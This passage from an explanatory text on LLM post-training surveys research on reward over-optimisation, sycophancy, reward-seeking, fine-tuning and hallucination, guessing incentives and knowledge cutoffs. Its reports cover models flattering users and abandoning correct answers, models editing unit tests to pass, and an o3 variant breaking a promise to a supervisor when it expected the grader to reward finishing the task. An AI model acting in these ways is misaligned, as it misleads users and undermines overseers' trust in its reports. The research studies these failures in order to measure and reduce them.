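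Invented numbers can show how changes that look harmless individually could do this together. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66. If a second change with the same bias takes another 20% from the primary reward, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the narrow lead, as it does with a narrow majority among labellers.

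### Measuring over-optimisation

Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. According to the adage known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Measuring how quickly this happens in RLHF would require the true score at every stage of training, and therefore a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of the human judges.

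The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the truth. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these judgments to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Some runs used PPO and others used best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

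As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers plotted both against the KL divergence, the measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β ln d)

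α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β how quickly it wears off. In reinforcement learning the gold score peaks where d = e^(α/β − 1), and is back at its starting level once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. The next table uses invented constants, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 0.6 for each unit of d:

| KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
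|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 9.0 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

A developer who could see only the proxy column would think that training was going well throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Proxies were harder to over-optimise when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

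Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from random error in the proxy. If half the variation in proxy scores is noise, selecting high-scoring answers yields about half the improvement that the proxy indicates. This kind of noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra length stops being useful.

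Developers can reduce this problem by collecting fresh judgments as the model changes and training a new proxy on them. According to the formula, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. In the table's example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 10 from 1.39 to 4.17. This calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

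*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model does not by itself avoid the problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a newer law that accounts for the amount of preference data. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

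The experiment treats the gold model's judgements as correct by definition, so it captures only the proxy's failure to predict those judgements. Human raters can also approve of responses that are bad for them, and this seems the better explanation for GPT-4o. If OpenAI had only over-optimised an inaccurate prediction of what users like, the trial users should have disliked the result, but they seemed to like it.

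### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Anthropic researchers had studied this question two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are now obsolete, but the researchers' analysis of the feedback behind such behaviour is still useful.

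"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested which features of an answer predict people's choices, using GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

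In a harder test, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeable answer, but on the most difficult misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

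The 95% figure exaggerates the problem, because it compares a bare correction with an agreeable answer that the researchers selected from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model. The raters also had no internet access. The test was therefore a deliberate attempt to fool the judges. However, selecting answers for a high score resembles reinforcement learning, which also searches for whatever scores well.

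Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. In best-of-n sampling, the assistants gave in to users' wrong answers less often. During reinforcement learning, they gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question with three collections of human preferences. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. People do not simply reward flattery, but training can amplify even a small bias, particularly one concentrated in conversations about personal matters. The paper cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that users can prefer and trust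 sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people.

### Pleasing a program instead of a person

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades the model's output, so flattery doesn't raise the reward. The model can still learn to try to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model that considers cheating on a test and decides against it only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

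Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it looks like good behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Meinke's team at Apollo Research working with OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from the behaviour developers want. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured whether they followed the grader's preference or the users'.

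They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training.

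The team also replaced quotation marks with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
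| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the other set, in which the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The model could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

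This is good evidence, but only about one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. These versions also lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the trend was weaker and less certain. In December 2026, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning of the relevant kind. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable measurements, so a negative result is hard to interpret.

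Training on varied tasks could encourage reward-seeking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of task has its own trick that raises the success rate by 10 points, while working out what the grader will reward adds 2 points on every task. With one kind of task, the trick helps more. If the developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 kinds, each trick raises the average success rate by only 0.1 points, while working out what the grader will reward still raises it by 2.

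*Physics of RL* makes this argument precise with a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, the variety that developers usually add to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could also make it reason about reward more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want to use such measurements to test them.

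### In defence of human feedback

OpenAI noticed the problem and began to reverse the update within four days of starting the rollout. Human judgment exposed the problem, and expert testers had sensed that something was off even when the automated tests looked fine. The episode is therefore a better argument against relying on one quick kind of human feedback than against human feedback in general. A click takes a second and records how an answer felt at the time, while a tester can spend hours with a model and explain what is wrong with it.

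This defence has limits. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and caught the fault only afterwards. The flattery was also blatant, and a milder version could have passed the same tests and stayed in place for months, especially if users liked it.

Replacing human raters with programs causes other failures. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, trained two models on programming problems and rewarded them when their code passed tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that one of these models, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also responded far more to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model did. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A checker that gives no credit for admitting ignorance rewards guessing. No program can check advice or companionship, and AI judges have biases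 of their own.

Developers can also correct sycophancy once they measure it. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful answers from Claude 2's reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The agents devised training methods that significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents had public benchmarks, whereas OpenAI's release process in April 2025 had no measure of sycophancy.

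## Whether fine-tuning teaches facts or only manner

Post-training takes far less computation than pre-training, so it would be a convenient way to bring a model up to date. A developer could write a few thousand questions and answers about the past year and fine-tune the model on them. This will work only if fine-tuning can teach the model new facts, and fine-tuning may mostly change how the model presents what it learned in pre-training.

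Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that fine-tuning teaches mainly manner, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, and fine-tuning gets it to use the assistant's.

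### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had a similar style.

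Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, training on better answers and more varied prompts helped, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

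These percentages include ties, so people still preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The raters also judged whether an answer was good, which is only loosely related to how much the model knows. The experiment shows that a decent assistant needs very little fine-tuning, and LIMA can't have learned much about the world from 1,000 examples. But the hypothesis also implies that a larger fine-tuning set would teach a model nothing new, and the experiment doesn't show that.

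### Assistants without fine-tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and used no fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. On 1,000 varied requests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat, the fine-tuned versions of the same models. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so anything in the answers that wasn't in the prompt came from pre-training.

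The team also measured how fine-tuning changes the choice of each token. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that fine-tuning changed most were largely words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Names, numbers and other factual content mostly stayed the same.

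This is good evidence that the two models have the same knowledge, but counting tokens understates how much fine-tuning matters. Changing "can" to "cannot" in "You can take these two medicines together" alters one word and reverses the advice. The base model was also given the assistant's answer so far at every step, so it benefited from all the earlier changes. The experiment would be harder to interpret with a recent model such as Olmo 3, whose base version was already trained on assistant-like text in mid-training.

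### Teaching a model facts it lacks

LIMA and the prompting experiments show how little fine-tuning an assistant needs. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data contains new facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. A single attempt is a poor test, because a model may get a question right with one prompt and wrong with another. They therefore asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model produced by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to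 sort the questions into four groups:

| Group | The model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
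| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions each, all with correct answers, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They stopped some runs when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and ran others for 50 passes, by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

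The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on the test questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. With further training, the model learned them too, and its accuracy fell.

None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat the lost accuracy as hallucination, in the narrow sense of wrong answers to questions the model could answer before. The loss was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts learned:

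accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. The measured accuracy was 43.0% at its peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of about 4 points is close to the measured one.

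The damage is clearest when every training example comes from the same group:

| Training examples | All test questions, stopped at peak | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped at peak | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
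| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After learning 6,142 unknown facts, the model answered only 55.8% of the highly known questions correctly. The natural mix, with all four groups in their usual proportions, did much less harm. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set, so learning where places are located could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

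The first two rows of the table count against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Both training sets used the same format and contained facts that the model at least partly knew. Training on the facts it was unsure of led to 69.9% accuracy on other "maybe known" questions, compared with 60.1% for the other set. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model better at using its knowledge, which is more than a change of style.

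### Why this is a poor way to move a cutoff

Facts about events after a model's cutoff are unknown to the model. If a developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand of them and stops early, it will learn few of them. If training continues until it has learned them all, it may start getting older facts wrong. A few thousand facts would also cover very little of what happens in a year.

The experiment has some important gaps, however. The unknown facts were obscure rather than recent, such as the location of a small town. None replaced something the model had already learned, as the name of a country's new prime minister would. Each fact also appeared in only one question, whereas news articles would repeat it many times in different words. The researchers didn't test whether the model could use a newly learned fact when asked about it differently. They used one model, short answers and no other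 training tasks, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning on long answers or a broad mixture of requests. The results also don't rule out teaching a model new facts through continued pre-training on recent text or by editing particular facts in its weights.

The basic result has held up on other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts kept out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

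They also found a way to avoid most of the damage. They fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then added a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's, much like the KL penalty in InstructGPT. The model still learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. When they instead updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model kept its old knowledge but learned just 1% of the new facts. This method suits developers who want to change only a model's manner.

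Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that training a model on new facts makes it generally more prone to giving answers that its earlier training doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the random labels. A general tendency to make things up should have caused similar drops with both sets. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones about similar-looking things because the network represents them in similar ways.

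This explanation fits the invented places well, but it is less obvious why learning locations should damage knowledge of who founded a company, so a general habit may still contribute. The explanation also suggests that news could be especially awkward to teach, because it mostly concerns people, companies and countries that the model already represents. Kaplan and colleagues did not test facts that change over time, but their results weaken the case that adding new facts through fine-tuning must damage old knowledge. The stronger objections to moving a cutoff this way are the number of facts the developer would have to collect and the lack of evidence that the model could use them flexibly.

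### Why models guess

A developer who can't teach a model certain facts can at least train it to respond "I don't know" when asked about them. Gekhman and colleagues tried this by substituting that response for the answers in the half of a training set that was unknown to the model. At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That accuracy was the same after 50 passes through the training set.

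Of all the test questions, this model got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The version trained on the real answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Most people would trust the first model more, but it would rank lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is a major reason why assistants still make things up. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a random date, and nothing by answering "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

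Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
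|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Benchmarks affect which training methods and model versions developers keep, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes a model's weights directly. If one of the model's eight answers to a question is a lucky guess that earns a reward of 1, training discourages an honest "I don't know", which earns 0, exactly as much as a wrong answer.

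Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically that pre-training, and not only scoring, produces errors about arbitrary facts that appear rarely in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate. Models may be particularly prone to such errors about events from just before the cutoff, which are sparse in the training text.

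Before post-training, however, a model's probabilities can be a fairly good guide to whether it is right. On multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was right about as often as its probabilities implied, and reinforcement learning made them less accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly about incentives to guess, but they don't establish how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from those incentives.

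### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions in areas such as law, health and software, 3,000 in the current version, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30/40, or 75%.

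Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported in *AA-Omniscience* that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, when the test was new. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Grok 4's rate was 64%.

A year later, the leading models answered many more questions correctly but differed greatly in how often they guessed. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 79%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which means it guessed on roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Two Google models released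 that autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one, guessed only 4% of the time.

A high guessing rate matters less in a model that has more knowledge. Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are far fewer of these than for GPT-5. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest on the leaderboard, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may still be useful with search tools, because they can recognise when to look something up.

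Developers can reduce guessing without reducing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had done this, cutting the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Both rates come from an older set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the November figures. Developers have had a stronger reason to reduce guessing since October, when Artificial Analysis gave the test 15% of the weight in its main ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating.

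### What a model represents and what it answers

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the information inside six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with the answers they gave before and after post-training.

In the main experiment, the models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts included students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Laubrock also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt. If a probe can separate the two kinds of text, the network contains information that distinguishes them, whether or not that information affects its answers.

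The probes separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock found that post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ score by an average of 0.34. A d′ of 0 means chance, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like. A model that started at chance would, after a drop of 0.34, rate the AI text as more AI-like in only about 40% of human–AI pairs.

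A second experiment gave the opposite result. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The probes were nearly perfect in every model, but several base models handled the negation badly in their answers until post-training corrected this. In both experiments, the models had the information before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed how well they used it in their answers.

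Laubrock then tested whether the training data could control the direction of the change. He fine-tuned a base model from Ai2's Olmo 2 family on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it rank the chat messages the wrong way round. The model had apparently learned to rely on features that distinguish human from AI writing in news but point the other way in casual messages.

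This supports the idea that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal information intact. But when Laubrock combined layers from base and fine-tuned versions of two models, the change in authorship judgments came mainly from the early layers, so fine-tuning had altered more than the last steps of producing an answer. The evidence is also limited. The models were fairly small, and everything they had to judge was in the prompt, so the authorship experiment in particular provides little evidence about recalling facts from memory. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on negated statements, but not the one on authorship, because Laubrock can't share the texts.

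### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The superficial alignment hypothesis is most convincing about facts. Prompted base models can give good answers without any fine-tuning, and models learn new facts slowly from a small set of examples. But the claim that models learn "almost entirely" during pre-training describes how developers usually train them, not a limit of fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues taught small models thousands of facts by fine-tuning, with little damage to the old ones.

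The claim that fine-tuning teaches only manner is weaker for capabilities. Reinforcement learning more than doubled Olmo 3 Instruct's score in competition mathematics. Some of that gain probably came from using existing abilities more reliably, as in the chess experiments, but such a change is hard to call a matter of format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the stylistic changes that Lin and colleagues measured.

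Manner also comes partly from pre-training. In the Alignment Pretraining experiment, stories about well-behaved AI systems in the pre-training text still affected a model's choices after post-training.

Ordinary fine-tuning adds few facts, but it strongly affects how well a model uses the facts it has and whether it guesses when it lacks them. An assistant's knowledge of the world therefore usually ends at the same date as its base model's. Post-training has more influence over whether the assistant answers a question about later events with a guess or with "I don't know".

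## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

A model's reported cutoff, the date its developer publishes, can be misleading about a particular subject. A model whose training text runs to 2023 may still describe a tax rule or a football club as it was in 2020. Researchers therefore also look for the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given source or subject is current, and they have to test the model to find it.

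### Which version of a page does the model predict best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found effective cutoffs by using sources that exist in many dated versions. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and fetched each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. If a model trained mainly on the March 2020 text of a page, it should predict that wording better than the wording of 2017 or 2022. The procedure has four steps:

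1. Give the model the first 512 tokens of every version and compute the perplexity of each.
2. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and average the rest. This removes freak cases, such as a page that was only a redirect for one month.
3. Rescale the monthly averages so that the model's lowest month is 0 and its highest is 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
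4. Take the month with the lowest score as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, so for news the team collected 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise. In the models they could test this way, that point came in early 2020, about when the web text in the training data ended.

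The Wikipedia results were much less tidy:

| Models | Main training text | Separate copy of Wikipedia | Best-predicted Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | The Pile, a collection of 22 sources | March 2020, repeated three times | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | RefinedWeb, web pages up to February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | C4 and five web crawls, 2019 to 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
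| OLMo | C4 and 20 web crawls up to 2023 | March 2023 | Early 2020 |

C4 is a heavily filtered web crawl from April 2019. The three models trained on the Pile matched their reported Wikipedia date exactly, while the other models in the table were best at predicting pages about three or four years older than their newest text. The method seems fairly robust, since Pythia models of very different sizes gave the same month and a few hundred pages worked about as well as 5,000.

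### Old text in new crawls

These models' training collections are public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens and searched them for documents resembling each Wikipedia page. They kept a document if it differed from some version of the page by less than a fifth of its characters, and assigned it to the month whose version it most resembled.

Much of the text in a new web crawl is old. A 2023 crawl includes many copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier and never updated. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023, even though its developers had added a complete copy of Wikipedia from that year.

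Deduplication should have removed many of these copies, but it often failed. FalconRW excluded wikipedia.org but still included copies from other sites. C4's filter was supposed to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, yet it kept two documents that differed only in their spacing. Other copies differed only in their citation numbers. RedPajama even contained exact duplicates.

Copies matter because a model learns to give each wording a probability in line with how often it appears. Suppose eight copies of a page name a town's former mayor and two newer copies name the current one. The model minimizes its average loss by giving the old name a probability of 80% and the new one 20%. The loss is then 0.22 on the old name and 1.61 on the new one. Although the model was trained on the newer page, it predicts the older one better and will usually name the former mayor.

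A comparison between two sets of Pythia models supports this explanation. One set was trained on the original Pile, which included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. The other was trained on a deduplicated version, which lost those deliberate repeats, so the older copies in the web pages counted for more. The second set's effective cutoff was earlier and less sharp. Developers who want current knowledge may therefore have to deliberately repeat the newest version of a source, as well as remove old ones.

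### What the best-predicted version leaves out

A model with an early effective cutoff may still have read newer text. The cutoff shows which version dominates the training text, but a user may want to know the latest fact that the model can recall. Perplexity also depends on wording, and much of an article can be reworded without changing the facts. The method requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones.

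Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the results of the perplexity method with the dates on which training text ended. The average gap across 13 base models was 2.71 years. It was six months for the five models trained on the Pile and about four years for the other eight.

They got a closer estimate from grammar. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether it expected "was" or a form such as "is" or "will". People write about past years in the past tense, so the year in which the present and future forms become more likely is a clue to when the training text was written. This estimate differed from the end of the training text by 0.85 years on average. A version that included the month reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although it put one model's cutoff in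 January 2029.

Verb tense is therefore the better way to estimate when the training text ends. But it can't show whether a model's knowledge of tax law or football is current, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues wanted to know. For their purpose, most of the 2.71 years reflects stale text rather than measurement error.

### 1,713 questions about the news

Another approach is to ask a finished assistant about dated events and see after what date its answers get worse. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, did this with 1,713 questions, about seven for each week since the beginning of 2021. They started from some 80,000 news items, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and chose by hand those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but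 rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

Each model was prompted not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

Individual scores fluctuate because a model may miss a famous event or correctly guess an obscure one. The researchers therefore used changepoint detection, which divides a series into stretches with different averages. Each added break makes the averages fit the scores better, so the method applies a fixed penalty per break to avoid treating every fluctuation as a change.

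Suppose eight answers in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. With a break in the middle, the two halves average 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances from those averages add up to 1.5. If each break adds a penalty of 2, the total is 3.5, which is less than 6, so the method keeps the break. Another break would add another 2 to the total and could reduce the squared distances by at most 1.5, so the method adds no more. The algorithm the researchers used, PELT, finds the best set of breaks quickly by discarding dates that can't belong to it.

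The table compares the detected breaks with two other sources for each model's cutoff:

| Model | Developer's date | Detected breaks | Date the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

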